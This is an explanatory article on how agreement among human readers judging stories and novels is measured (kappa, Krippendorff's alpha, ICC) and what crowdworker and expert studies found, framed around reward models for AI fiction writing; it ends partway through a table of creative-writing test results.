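# Agreement among human readers judging the quality of stories and novels

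## How agreement between readers is measured

Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which different people's judgments of the same items match. Doctors measure it for diagnoses, and linguists measure it for the labels that annotators give to sentences. For fiction, it is how often people who read the same story or novel agree on how good it is. Researchers have studied this among crowdworkers, writers, editors and critics, but with different scales and statistics. Readers in a study that reports a figure of 0.7 can agree less than readers in a study that reports 0.3, so the statistics need to be explained before the findings.

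Agreement between readers matters to anyone who trains an AI system to write fiction, because the training needs a reward signal, a number rating each output. People cannot read and score every draft, so developers collect a smaller set of human judgments, train a second model, the reward model, to predict them, and use its predictions as the reward signal. The reward model inherits any disagreement in the judgments, and that disagreement also limits how accurately any model can predict one reader's choices. How much harm the disagreement does depends on whether it follows a pattern. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a 2008 survey of agreement statistics by Artstein and Poesio, describes simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which learning algorithms coped well with very noisy labels as long as the noise had no pattern. When the disagreements followed a pattern that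 an algorithm could learn, models trained on even highly consistent labels generalised badly.

### Forms of judgment

A holistic judgment is one overall verdict on a work, rather than separate verdicts on its plot, style and characters. Readers can give it as a score, such as one to five stars, or as a pass/fail judgment, such as an editor's acceptance or rejection. They can also make a pairwise comparison, in which they judge which of two texts is better.

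A score depends on how generous the reader is with high marks, and a pass/fail verdict depends on how high the reader sets the standard for passing. Pairwise comparison avoids both problems, since a generous reader is generous to both texts, but it doesn't record how much better one text is. A reader who finds two stories almost equal may therefore give the same answer as a reader who finds one of them far better.

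### Percent agreement and kappa

The simplest statistic is percent agreement, the share of items on which two readers give the same verdict. It is easy to understand but badly misleading, because it includes agreement that happens by chance. Suppose two readers sort stories into good and bad, each calls 90% of them good, and their verdicts are unrelated. They will both say "good" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the stories and both say "bad" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they will agree on 82% by chance.

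Artstein gives a more extreme example from the annotation of biology texts. In a text of over 19,000 words and symbols, about 200 mark the renaming of a gene. If two annotators each picked out 200 with none in common, they would still agree that 98% of the text has nothing to do with renaming. Percent agreement also depends on the number of categories. Two people who guess at random agree half the time on a two-way choice and a third of the time on a three-way choice, so percent agreement on a pass/fail test is not comparable with that on a five-point scale.

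Kappa corrects for luck. Write Ao for the observed agreement and Ae for the agreement expected by chance. Then

kappa = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

The numerator is how far the readers' agreement exceeds chance, and the denominator is the most it could exceed chance. For the two readers above, kappa is (0.82 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0. If they had agreed on 92% of the stories instead, with each still calling 90% good, kappa would be 0.10 / 0.18, or 0.56. Kappa is much lower than 92% because the readers often disagree about which stories to reject. Out of 100 stories, each reader rejects ten, but only six are rejected by both. Artstein and Poesio show algebraically that when one verdict is rare, kappa is close to the proportion of one reader's rare verdicts that the other reader shares, which here is six out of ten.

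Versions of kappa differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Cohen's kappa, for two readers, uses each reader's own rate of passing items, such as 30% for one and 40% for the other. Fleiss' kappa, for more than two, pools everyone's verdicts to estimate one common rate. Because three or more readers can partly agree, it measures observed agreement on each item as the share of pairs who agree. If three readers split two to one, one of the three pairs agrees, so the item contributes one third. The choice between pooled and separate rates seldom changes the result much. In a worked case in Artstein and Poesio, two annotators match on 70% of items, and the coefficient is 0.341 with pooled rates and 0.348 with separate ones.

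### Krippendorff's alpha

Kappa in its basic form treats every mismatch alike. If one reader gives a story four stars and another gives it five, kappa counts the same disagreement as it would for one star against five. Krippendorff's alpha allows for degrees. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it in terms of disagreement:

alpha = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average disagreement between verdicts on the same item. De is the average disagreement expected if the same verdicts were randomly reassigned among the items. When readers agree perfectly, Do is 0 and alpha is 1. When their verdicts on one story are no closer than verdicts on different stories, Do equals De and alpha is 0. Alpha is negative when readers disagree more than they would by chance.

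An example in Krippendorff shows that matching on most items can be little better than chance. Two observers label ten items 0 or 1 and match on six. Fourteen of their twenty labels are 0, so pairing the labels at random would produce mismatches on about 44% of items. The observers mismatch on 40%. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40/0.442, or 0.095, where 0 is the level expected by chance.

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of readers and allows for missing ratings, which matters for fiction because few studies can have everyone read everything. It leaves out any item rated by only one reader, since there is no other rating to compare. Researchers choose how to measure the size of a disagreement, and their choice affects the result. For one set of data, with four observers, twelve items and seven ratings missing, Krippendorff obtains 0.743 when every mismatch counts equally, 0.815 when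 the values are treated as ranks, and 0.849 when they are treated as points on an evenly spaced scale. An alpha for star ratings is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers state which kind of scale they assumed.

### The intraclass correlation

For numerical scores, many researchers prefer the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It comes from a different starting point. Scores vary, and some of the variation arises because the stories differ while the rest arises because the readers do. The ICC is the share that belongs to the stories:

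ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + error variance)

An ICC of 0.2 means that a fifth of the variance in scores comes from differences between the works, and four fifths comes from whatever makes readers score the same work differently. The formula counts all of those four fifths as "error", including any private taste, a reader's stable liking for particular works that others do not share. This label is a convention and should not be used to decide whether a reader made a mistake.

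Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, list ten forms of the ICC, which can give different values for the same scores. The right form depends on whether the same readers judged every item and whether the researchers want to generalise beyond those readers. It also depends on whether a reader who consistently gives higher scores counts as disagreeing with the others, and whether the ICC is meant to describe the reliability of one reader's scores or of the average of several readers' scores. These last two choices cause most of the confusion in studies of fiction.

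### Leniency and ranking

Leniency is a reader's habit of scoring everything higher or lower than others do. Suppose reader A gives five stories the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and reader B gives the same stories 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. They never give a story the same score, so percent agreement is zero. Yet they rank the stories identically, because B scores each one two points higher.

Whether these two readers agree depends on the form of ICC. The consistency form ignores a constant gap between readers, so here it equals 1. The absolute-agreement form counts the gap as error. The variance between the stories is 2.5, the variance between the two readers' average scores is 2, and there is no residual variance, so the absolute-agreement ICC is 2.5 / (2.5 + 2) = 0.56. Krippendorff's alpha, assuming an evenly spaced scale, is lower still with so few stories, at 0.40. The same pair of readers can therefore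 score 0, 0.40, 0.56 or 1, because each statistic measures a slightly different kind of agreement.

Whether a developer needs readers to agree on scores or only on rankings depends on the use. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains that differences in leniency hardly matter for picking out the most and least attractive faces from a set of photographs, but do matter for selecting every face above a fixed score. The same holds for stories. A developer who chooses the best of eight drafts by one reader's scores needs only that reader's ranking, but one who releases every story that scores above four needs the readers to mean the same thing by a four.

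Differences in leniency between raters can be large. Rosenbusch and Korthals (2025), in *Are some books better than others?*, split the variance in star ratings on Goodreads, a book review website, and found that differences between books accounted for 3.53% of it and differences between raters for 30.28%. Agreement is still poor after removing the rater differences, since books account for only about 5% of the remaining variance (3.53 out of 69.72). Most of the variance in the ratings comes from neither overall differences between books nor overall differences between raters. The rater share may also mix leniency with selection, since people on Goodreads choose what they read and some choose better for themselves than others.

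### One reader and a panel

Averages are steadier than single opinions. If several readers score a story and their errors are independent, the errors partly cancel, while the quality they all perceive stays. The Spearman-Brown formula says by how much. With r for the reliability of one reader and k for the number of readers,

reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The formula follows from the definition of the ICC, because averaging over k readers divides the error variance by k and leaves the variance between stories unchanged. If a single reader's reliability is 0.2, the reliability of a ten-reader panel's average is 2 / (1 + 1.8) = 0.71.

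| Reliability of one reader | Average of 3 | Average of 5 | Average of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

Published figures follow the formula closely. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, raters scored chatbots' answers about recovery from spinal surgery. The ICC for accuracy was 0.250 for one rater and 0.500 for the average of three. For relevance, it was 0.154 and 0.353.

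Papers often report only the panel figure, which is probably the easiest thing to misread in the literature on fiction. A panel figure of 0.71 means that a second panel of ten, drawn from the same kind of readers, would produce much the same average scores, though the individual readers may have disagreed with each other. The panel figure can be much higher than the figure for a single rater. In *Development of a Performance Monitoring Instrument for Rating Explosives Search Dog Performance*, raters judged, among other things, how well handlers' dogs stayed under control. The panel's ICC was 0.752, above the researchers' cutoff of 0.7 for good reliability, but the ICC for a single rater was 0.168. The scores of at least one pair of raters correlated at −0.66, so those two tended to rank the dogs in opposite orders.

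When a study gives only the panel reliability R and the number of readers k, the reliability of a single reader is r = R / (k − (k − 1)R). A reported 0.80 from a panel of eight means a single-reader reliability of 0.33. Some papers give Cronbach's alpha, which is not the same as Krippendorff's alpha. Cronbach's is the consistency ICC for a whole panel, which ignores differences in how leniently readers score and rises with the number of readers, so it is usually the highest agreement figure that a set of scores can give.

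Koo and Li sensibly recommend choosing between the single-reader and multi-reader figures by how people will use the judgments, regardless of how many raters took part in the reliability study. For example, the single-reader figure suits a reward model trained on one reader's judgment of each story, while the five-reader figure suits a model trained on the average of five readers' judgments.

### Narrow ranges and lopsided scores

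Every coefficient described above depends on the stories as well as on the readers. For example, if readers with an error variance of 1 rate a mixture of schoolwork, amateur fiction and prizewinners, in which the variance in quality is 3, the ICC is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. If the same readers rate a magazine's shortlist, in which the variance in quality is only 0.5, the ICC falls to 0.33. They read just as carefully, but the stories differ less in quality. Koo and Li warn that a low ICC may reflect a lack of variety among the items, or a small sample, and advise researchers to use at least 30 varied items and three raters.

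It is risky to assume that an agreement coefficient from one collection of stories applies to another, because coefficients tend to be lower when the stories differ less in quality. Statisticians call this effect restriction of range. Drafts that one AI system writes for one prompt are likely to be more alike than the stories in a deliberately mixed sample, so readers are likely to agree less about them than the mixed sample suggested.

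Kappa has a similar problem. If nearly all the stories pass, chance agreement is so high that a few mismatches lower kappa sharply. Some researchers therefore use a different coefficient. In *Narrative-UFET*, Gupta, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) had annotators rate short machine-written narratives from one to five on six qualities, such as grammar, plot and creativity. Because every annotator gave mostly threes or higher, the researchers used AC2, a coefficient by the statistician Kilem Gwet that assumes little chance agreement when scores cluster at one end. They reported values from 0.45 to 0.89, with the lowest for creativity.

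The effect of that switch can be large. In its simplest form, with two categories and no weights, Gwet's method sets chance agreement at 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of verdicts in one category. For the two unrelated readers who each passed 90% of stories, chance agreement is 0.18 and the coefficient is (0.82 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.78, whereas kappa was 0. One argument for Gwet's approach is that if almost all the stories really are good, two readers who say so are mostly right, and a coefficient near zero seems unfair to them. Artstein and Poesio consider the low value justified, because reliability means the ability to tell categories apart, and readers who passed everything without looking would also be mostly right. Their argument is the better one for a reward signal, which has to separate better stories from worse ones. AC2 values for skewed scores should not be compared with kappa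 values as if they measured the same thing.

### Agreement and validity

High agreement does not show that a judgment is right. Two readers who scored stories by word count would agree perfectly, but their scores would not measure literary quality. Artstein and Poesio note that two observers of the same event may share a prejudice and both be wrong. Readers of fiction can share a dislike of dialect or a weakness for ornate sentences, and a coefficient does not show whether their agreement comes from such a bias or from shared insight.

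In most annotation work, low agreement implies that someone made a mistake or that the categories do not suit the material. With fiction, readers who judge competently may also disagree because they want different things from a story.

Agreement coefficients also assume that each judge decided alone, so they do not measure reliability when judges have influenced one another. Artstein and Poesio say that data cannot be used to measure reproducibility if annotators discussed their decisions or settled them by majority vote. They raise a similar worry about experts who have worked together for years and may agree because they know what their colleagues are looking for. For the same reason, a committee's unanimous decision after a long discussion does not show inter-rater reliability.

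### Verbal labels

Researchers often describe coefficients in words, using conventional scales. For kappa, they usually use the scale Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, which calls agreement "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" from 0.21 to 0.40, "moderate" to 0.60, "substantial" to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. In content analysis, the systematic coding of texts, researchers have commonly required 0.80 and drawn only tentative conclusions from values between 0.67 and 0.80. For the ICC, Koo and Li suggest "poor" below 0.5, "moderate" to 0.75, "good" to 0.9 and "excellent" above that, though they state that there are no standard values for acceptable reliability. A coefficient of 0.45 would therefore be moderate on Landis and Koch's scale, poor on Koo and Li's, and too low for even tentative conclusions in content analysis.

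Labels such as "substantial" also don't show whether a score is for a single reader or the average of a panel. In *A critical appraisal of guidelines and recommendations*, four reviewers rated medical guidelines. From the same ratings, the mean ICC was 0.73 for a single reviewer, labeled "substantial" agreement, and 0.91 for the average of the four, labeled "almost perfect".

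## Crowdworkers and students rating short stories

Researchers who build story-writing programs often test them by paying non-specialists to score the output. Many of these readers are students or crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for a few cents each. Several readers usually score each text on the same scale, so researchers can calculate how closely they agree.

### HANNA

*Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (Chhun, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) introduced HANNA, a collection of 1,056 short stories. For each of 96 short prompts, it has one story by a person and ten by different computer systems, including GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Three workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, scored each story from one to five on six criteria but gave no overall score. The criteria were relevance to the prompt, coherence (how much the story made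 sense), empathy (how well the reader understood the characters' emotions), surprise (how unexpected the ending was), engagement and complexity.

Chhun and colleagues report the ICC for the average of three workers' ratings, using a version that counts differences in leniency as disagreement. The last column below gives the reliability of one worker's ratings, calculated from each reported figure R as R / (3 − 2R).

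| Criterion | Average of three workers | 95% confidence interval | One worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 0.56 | 0.48–0.63 | 0.30 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.18–0.65 | 0.24 |
| Engagement | 0.46 | 0.34–0.55 | 0.22 |
| Empathy | 0.34 | 0.25–0.41 | 0.15 |
| Coherence | 0.29 | 0.10–0.48 | 0.12 |
| Surprise | 0.28 | 0.16–0.37 | 0.11 |

Agreement between individual workers is low on every criterion. Differences between the stories account for only about 15% of the variance in empathy scores. By the Spearman-Brown formula, an average score would need more than 20 workers per story to reach a reliability of 0.8 for empathy, and about ten even for complexity.

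One prompt describes an afterlife in which a dead exterminator must fight every creature he killed. The three workers gave the human-written story 5, 2 and 4 for both relevance and coherence, and 1, 3 and 4 for complexity. The worker who rated the story most coherent also rated it least complex.

Three workers supplied 2,490 of the 3,168 sets of scores, an average of 830 stories each, so other workers might have produced noticeably different coefficients.

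Mixing human and machine stories probably raised agreement, since averages over all six criteria ranged from 1.86 for the weakest system to 3.76 for the human stories. The range of scores may also explain some of the differences in agreement between criteria. Average complexity ranged from 1.45 for the weakest system to 3.73 for the human stories, while average surprise ranged only from 1.56 to 3.15. But workers agreed much less about coherence than about complexity, even though its averages ranged almost as widely, from 2.38 to 4.43.

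### Disagreement about coherence and logic

Surprisingly, workers agreed less about whether a story made sense than about whether it was engaging. The confidence interval for coherence is wide, so this difference could be due to chance, but a later study found something similar.

In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (Liu, Muston and colleagues, 2026), three annotators judged 200 texts of a few sentences each. Each text retold a very short story after one event in it had changed. In one story, a girl's trip to Paris became a plane crash. People wrote 50 of the new endings and language models wrote 150. The annotators used three-point scales to judge whether each text was logical (free of internal contradictions), rational (without breaks in cause or context) and complete (keeping the key stages of the original plot). They also marked stages of the plot, such as a disruption or an attempt to repair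 it, and the researchers used the number of different stages to calculate a "narrativity" score from one to five.

For the average of three annotators, the ICC was 0.67 for "rational", 0.64 for "narrativity", 0.58 for "complete" and 0.36 for "logical". The equivalent ICCs for one annotator are 0.40, 0.37, 0.32 and 0.16. Again, readers agreed least about a property that seems close to a matter of fact, in this case whether a story is logical.

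The annotators' explanations suggest why. In one text, Evan goes to buy a bicycle, forgets his money, and looks around the store for something else he can afford. One annotator gave it the lowest mark for logic, because a man without money can't afford anything. Another gave it the highest mark, assuming that Evan had forgotten only the large sum he had set aside for the bicycle and still had his usual cash. Both had read the text carefully. A very short story leaves much unsaid, so whether readers find a contradiction in it can depend on what they assume.

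Most of these coefficients are higher than those in HANNA, but they do not show that readers agree more about quality. The annotators had narrow definitions and worked examples to follow, and a dull retelling can still be logical, rational and complete. Liu and colleagues chose to measure whether a text worked as a narrative because they think the search for universally good storytelling is hopeless. They also picked the 50 stories for which three language models had produced the most varied endings, which probably raised the ICC.

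### Ranking systems and ranking stories

Readers who disagree about individual stories can still agree about which system writes better ones. In *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?*, Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel (2024) averaged the HANNA scores over all the stories by each system. They compared the ranking of systems from one worker's scores with the ranking from the average of all three workers. The mean correlation was 0.73, where 1 means the rankings are identical. This somewhat overstates the agreement, because the average includes each worker's own scores.

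Averaging explains most of the difference, because a worker's errors partly cancel over the 96 stories each system wrote. A few crowdworkers may therefore be enough to decide which of two systems is better. A reward signal requires scoring individual outputs, which is harder, so the relevant agreement figures are those for individual stories.

### Two studies with higher figures

Gupta and colleagues, using Gwet's AC2, report the highest coefficients in recent work. They took 100 machine-written, ten-sentence narratives from each of two versions of their dataset. Two annotators scored each set on six qualities, and eight of the twelve resulting coefficients were above 0.8.

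Unrelated ratings can produce a high AC2 on a five-point scale, as in the earlier pass/fail example. Suppose two readers each toss a coin to rate every story four or five. They match half the time and differ by one point otherwise. With the common linear weights, AC2 counts a one-point gap as 0.75 of a match, so their observed agreement is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875.

A weighted kappa would treat all of this as luck and give 0. Gwet's method estimates chance agreement as

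Ae = T / (q(q − 1)) × Σ p(1 − p)

where q is the number of points on the scale, T is the sum of the weights over every possible pair of scores, and p is the share of verdicts at each point. Here q is 5, T is 15 and the sum is 0.25 + 0.25, so Ae is 15/20 × 0.5 = 0.375. AC2 is then (0.875 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375) = 0.80.

The narratives in the study had similarly bunched scores, with annotators' averages between 3.56 and 4.80. The annotators probably agreed more often than they would have by chance, but the coefficients can't show how much more. At least part of the low agreement on creativity came from one annotator being more lenient than the other. In the version of the dataset with the lowest coefficient, their averages for creativity were 4.57 and 3.56.

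The second study, *LLM Review* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), measured how closely human readers agreed with an AI judge. Nine students rated machine-written science fiction stories of about 300 words on five qualities, including character depth and world-building, using a scale from zero to five. The researchers averaged the nine students' scores and compared the average with the AI judge's scores, reporting ICCs between 0.58 and 0.65. They did not report how closely the students agreed with one another.

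The students' correlation with the AI judge gives a rough minimum for their agreement with each other. Apart from sampling error, an average cannot correlate with anything else by more than the square root of its own reliability. The students' average correlated with the AI judge's scores at between 0.61 and 0.69, depending on the quality rated, so its reliability was at least about 0.37 to 0.47. For an average of nine students, that implies a single-reader reliability of at least 0.06 to 0.09. The true figure could be far higher, so the study is weak evidence on whether students agree more than crowdworkers do.

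### Careless readers

Some disagreement among crowdworkers comes from inattention. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer gave an early warning about this in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (2021). According to the survey *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), they found that expert readers such as English teachers could tell human texts from machine-written ones, but crowdworkers could not. Machine texts were far cruder then than they are now, so workers who missed that difference were unlikely to agree on subtler ones. Chhun and colleagues followed Karpinska and colleagues' advice and showed workers the human story alongside the one they were scoring, to give them a common standard.

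*COMPASS* (2022) describes an earlier test by Ippolito and colleagues, in which crowdworkers judged passages that filled gaps in stories. One question in eleven was an attention check, and the workers did little better on it than random guessing.

Careless readers lower agreement quickly. Suppose attentive readers have a single-reader reliability of 0.30, but one reader in four gives random scores. Two readers picked at random are both attentive only 56% of the time (0.75 × 0.75), so the reliability falls to about 0.17. Removing the random scorers would restore it to 0.30.

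Researchers train and screen their readers. Chhun and colleagues accepted only workers with Mechanical Turk's "Masters" qualification, asked them to name the first character mentioned in the story, and rejected any judgment made in under 30 seconds. These checks do not depend on the worker's opinion of the story.

In *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) asked 64 annotators to judge AI-written feedback on very short stories, many of which the researchers had deliberately damaged, for example by swapping two sentences. The annotators completed a tutorial and passed a quiz on stories that experts had already judged. After each batch, the researchers looked at how long each annotator took and how often that person agreed with the others, and checked by hand the work of anyone unusual on either measure. They replaced about 360 responses from annotators who failed this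 check.

When the feedback called a story perfect, three annotators said whether they agreed that it was good as it was. Krippendorff's alpha, which here measures agreement between individual readers rather than the reliability of a panel average, was only 0.15. Pairs of annotators gave the same yes-or-no answer 58% of the time, compared with about 51% expected by chance. The annotators agreed almost completely (alpha 0.95) on whether the feedback called the story perfect or suggested changes, so carelessness is unlikely to explain most of their disagreement about the stories.

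They still agreed to some extent. On average, they accepted 58% of the undamaged stories as good enough, compared with 30% to 42% of the damaged ones, depending on the type of damage.

### Screening by agreement

Rashkin and colleagues do not report agreement before screening, so the size of any improvement is unknown. Removing readers because they disagree with the rest almost always raises the coefficient, but the increase can be misleading.

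Suppose ten careful readers score a set of stories. Six care mostly about plot and four about style. Scores correlate at 0.5 between readers with the same preference and at 0 between readers with different ones, so the average correlation over all pairs is 0.23. Each plot reader's average correlation with the other nine is 0.28, and each style reader's is 0.17. If the researchers drop every reader whose average is below 0.2, they lose all four style readers, and the average correlation over all pairs rises from 0.23 to 0.5.

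The agreement coefficient in this example is higher because it describes a narrower group of readers. None of the readers was careless, and their judgment did not improve. A reward model trained on the remaining scores would learn to favour plot, and the higher coefficient would make its training data look better than before.

Tests with a right answer, such as naming a character or spotting a swapped sentence, are a safer basis for removing raters. Low agreement can still be a reason to check a rater's work, which is how Rashkin and colleagues used it, but it doesn't by itself justify removing the rater.

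### Reading conditions

Some of the disagreement in HANNA is probably due to haste, even among attentive crowdworkers, and slower readers might agree more. Chhun and colleagues paid $0.28 per story and expected each one to take 90 to 120 seconds. In their 2024 paper, they describe the stories in their setting as 500 to 1,000 words long. At 250 words a minute, a 500-word story takes two minutes to read, and raters also needed time to read the human story beside it and give six scores.

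The machine-written stories, on the other hand, probably raise the agreement figures, because many had glaring faults. Readers can agree that a garbled story is worse than a competent one without sharing a taste in fiction. Stories by newer models may produce less of this agreement. Chhun and colleagues added stories by five language models released in 2023 and used one of the five, Beluga-13B, to score all the stories, including its own. The five models' averages were between 3.84 and 4.08, compared with 2.63 for GPT-2 and 1.49 for the weakest of the older systems. These are not human scores, but they suggest that recent models' stories differ much less in quality.

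Raters can also agree because they attend to the same surface features of a text. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* cites Clark and colleagues' finding that crowdworkers tend to judge machine-written text more by its form than its content. If so, some of their agreement may be about grammar and fluency even when they are asked about the story.

None of these texts is long enough to show whether a reader would stay interested in a novel. The readers also didn't choose what they read, which avoids the self-selection that affects Goodreads ratings but gives stories to people who would normally avoid them. Students recruited through a university mailing list may disagree more about a science fiction story than regular readers of the genre would.

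## Expert readers rating short stories

In most studies that compare the two groups, people who write, teach or sell fiction for a living agree with each other about short stories more than crowdworkers do, often by a wide margin. This may be because crowdworkers read in haste or have little practice in judging fiction. However, the highest published figures are for averages over large panels, and some come from sets of texts that differed so much in quality that agreement was easy.

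### The consensual assessment technique

Most of the older evidence comes from psychologists who study creativity. Many of them use the consensual assessment technique, which Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. It assumes that people who know a field can recognise creative work in it even if they cannot define creativity, so a work counts as creative to the extent that they independently agree it is.

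*A Scattered CAT* (Cseh and Jeffries, 2019) lists Amabile's rules for judges. Judges need experience in the field, and they work alone, without training or criteria. Each judge sees the works in a different random order and scores them relative to one another, so a high score means only that a story is creative compared with the others in the set.

Creativity is not quite the same as quality. Baer, Kaufman and Gentile (2004), in *Extension of the Consensual Assessment Technique to Nonparallel Creative Products*, quote typical instructions that ask judges to rate creativity alone, while acknowledging that it probably overlaps with aesthetic appeal, organisation and richness of imagery. The scores are still holistic judgments, and are probably close to the ratings the same judges would give for a story's quality.

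Researchers usually report Cronbach's alpha for the whole panel and treat 0.70 as the minimum. A large panel can reach that easily. Ten judges reach it when the reliability of a single judge is only 0.19, and twenty reach it at 0.10. Amabile advised researchers to choose the number of judges mainly by how many they needed for acceptable agreement, so a team whose judges agree only weakly can reach the minimum by adding more.

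Researchers may also discard ratings from panels whose members disagree. *Furious Activity vs. Understanding* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2013) describes a study by Maud Hickey in which three composers disagreed so much about children's musical compositions that she could not use their ratings. Music teachers agreed with one another about the same pieces, and so did groups of schoolchildren. If other researchers have left out panels like the composers, published studies overstate how much experts agree.

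### Thirteen judges of student writing

Baer, Kaufman and Gentile applied the technique to writing by American eighth-graders, who are about 13 or 14 years old. Their thirteen judges were writers and editors, writing teachers, and psychologists who study creativity. Each judge scored all 103 stories, 103 personal narratives and 102 poems on a six-point scale. The researchers encouraged the judges to sort each set into low, medium and high piles before splitting the piles into six levels. This discourages judges from giving everything the same score.

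Cronbach's alpha was 0.957 for narratives, 0.940 for stories and 0.868 for poems. With thirteen judges, those figures imply single-reader reliabilities of 0.63, 0.55 and 0.34. Baer and colleagues note that their alphas exceed those in almost all earlier studies. They say the likely reason is that the writing came from a national survey of schools and covered every level of ability, so some pieces were plainly better than others.

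They also tried a more conservative estimate, drawing three random pairs of judges for each kind of writing and correlating their scores. The average was 0.76 for stories, 0.79 for personal narratives and 0.66 for poems. These averages are hard to reconcile with the alphas if they measure agreement between two typical judges. Alpha draws on all 78 pairs that thirteen judges can form, and if the typical pair had correlated at 0.66 on the poems, alpha would have been about 0.96 instead of 0.868. The three pairs may have happened to agree more than most, or the published figures may describe the average of two judges' scores, which is steadier than either judge's scores alone. The figures of 0.63, 0.55 and 0.34 are safer to quote because they use all the ratings.

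### Experts and novices on the same texts

Two studies gave the same texts to published writers and to ordinary students. For the first, *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) collected 205 very short science fiction poems by college students. Each had three lines and fewer than 17 syllables, though writers could add stanzas. Ten published poets and 106 student participants in psychology research rated the poems for creativity.

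The second study used 205 short stories by college students, each titled "Execution" or "2305". Ten professional writers and 106 students rated them from one to ten. In their 2013 paper, Kaufman and colleagues added 41 people with intermediate experience, whom they call quasi-experts: students doing creativity research, students training as teachers, and working English teachers.

The last column of the table below is calculated from the panel's alpha. The student figures are for panels of ten because, with 106 raters, almost any shared tendency produces a high alpha.

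| Texts | Raters | Panel alpha | One reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 10 professional writers | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Stories | 41 quasi-experts | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| Stories | Students, in tens | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Poems | 10 published poets | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Poems | Students, in tens | 0.58 | 0.12 |

Differences between the stories explain more than half the variance in a professional writer's scores but only a tenth of the variance in a student's. Agreement among students also depended on who was on the panel, with alpha ranging from 0.35 to 0.75 across 100 random panels of ten.

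Expertise may not explain the whole gap. The students took part for course credit and had to rate more than 200 stories, so some of them probably stopped paying attention. The quasi-experts received a small payment. One group was undergraduates training to teach elementary school, who had graded some pupils' work but had no special training in literature. The least consistent of the four quasi-expert groups still had an alpha of 0.86, which implies a reliability of at least 0.34 for one rater, more than three times the figure for the course-credit students. A little experience and a reason to take care seem to improve agreement considerably.

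### Whether novices share the experts' taste

Low agreement among students could mean that each perceives what the experts perceive, but less consistently. It could also mean that students as a group prefer different things. Averaging over many raters helps separate these possibilities because it shows what the group has in common.

For the stories, the average scores of ten random students correlated at 0.56 with those of the professional writers. Unreliable averages hold a correlation down, and dividing by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities estimates what it would be without that effect:

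0.56 / √(0.93 × 0.53) = 0.80

Individual students' scores were mostly noise or personal taste, but as a group the students liked much the same stories as the professionals.

The result for the poems was very different. The students' average correlated at only 0.216 with the poets' average, although both averages were reliable. The same correction raises the correlation only to 0.24. The students shared a taste in poems, but it was largely different from the poets' taste. They also gave higher scores, with a mean of 4.47 against the poets' 3.09. With more students, Kaufman and colleagues would have measured the students' taste more precisely, but the students' average would not have moved much closer to the poets'.

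Interest in writing may matter as much as credentials. Kaufman and colleagues' 2013 paper also reports an earlier study in which gifted young writers rated poems and stories. Their ratings correlated with experts' at 0.78 for poems and 0.77 for stories. The poems differed from those behind the 0.216 figure, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that people who care about a form learn its standards well before they publish in it.

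Outside writing, experts do not always agree with each other more than novices do. Cseh and Jeffries cite a study of fashion illustrations in which three experts were no more consistent than three novices, and they quote Amabile's remark that artists had no clear advantage over non-artists in judging collages. They conclude that expertise raises agreement only sometimes, and that nobody yet knows when. Very small panels make such comparisons imprecise. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that experts agree in every genre just because they agree about student stories.

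### The Torrance Test of Creative Writing

Studies of AI writing have mostly replaced the single creativity score with specific questions. For *Art or Artifice?* (2023), Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues asked eight writers and writing teachers how they would assess a short story, then condensed their 126 answers into fourteen yes-or-no questions. They called the set the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, after an older psychological test of creative thinking. A story's score is the number of yes answers a reader gives.

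The trial used twelve stories from *The New Yorker*. Three language models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, each wrote a story from a one-sentence summary of each plot. This gave 48 stories in twelve groups of four, averaging 1,400 words per story. Ten new experts judged them: four university teachers of creative writing, two literary agents and four writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the standard American graduate degree for writers. Three experts read each group without knowing who or what had written the stories, which produced 2,016 verdicts in total.

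Fleiss' kappa averaged 0.41 over the fourteen tests. For each test, the table gives kappa and the share of verdicts that were passes. The last column gives an estimate of the kappa that would arise from the difference between magazine and machine stories alone, as explained below.

| Test | *New Yorker* passes | Machine passes | Kappa | Kappa from origin alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than one level of meaning | 89% | 6% | 0.66 | 0.64 |
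| Original theme and content | 75% | 10% | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Ending feels earned | 92% | 20% | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Convincing range of perspectives | 72% | 15% | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Original form | 64% | 4% | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Free of cliché | 92% | 22% | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Pacing | 94% | 41% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Surprising but fitting turns | 89% | 20% | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Sophisticated language | 89% | 19% | 0.37 | 0.40 |
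| Setting believable to the senses | 94% | 39% | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Balance of inner and outer life | 92% | 24% | 0.32 | 0.35 |
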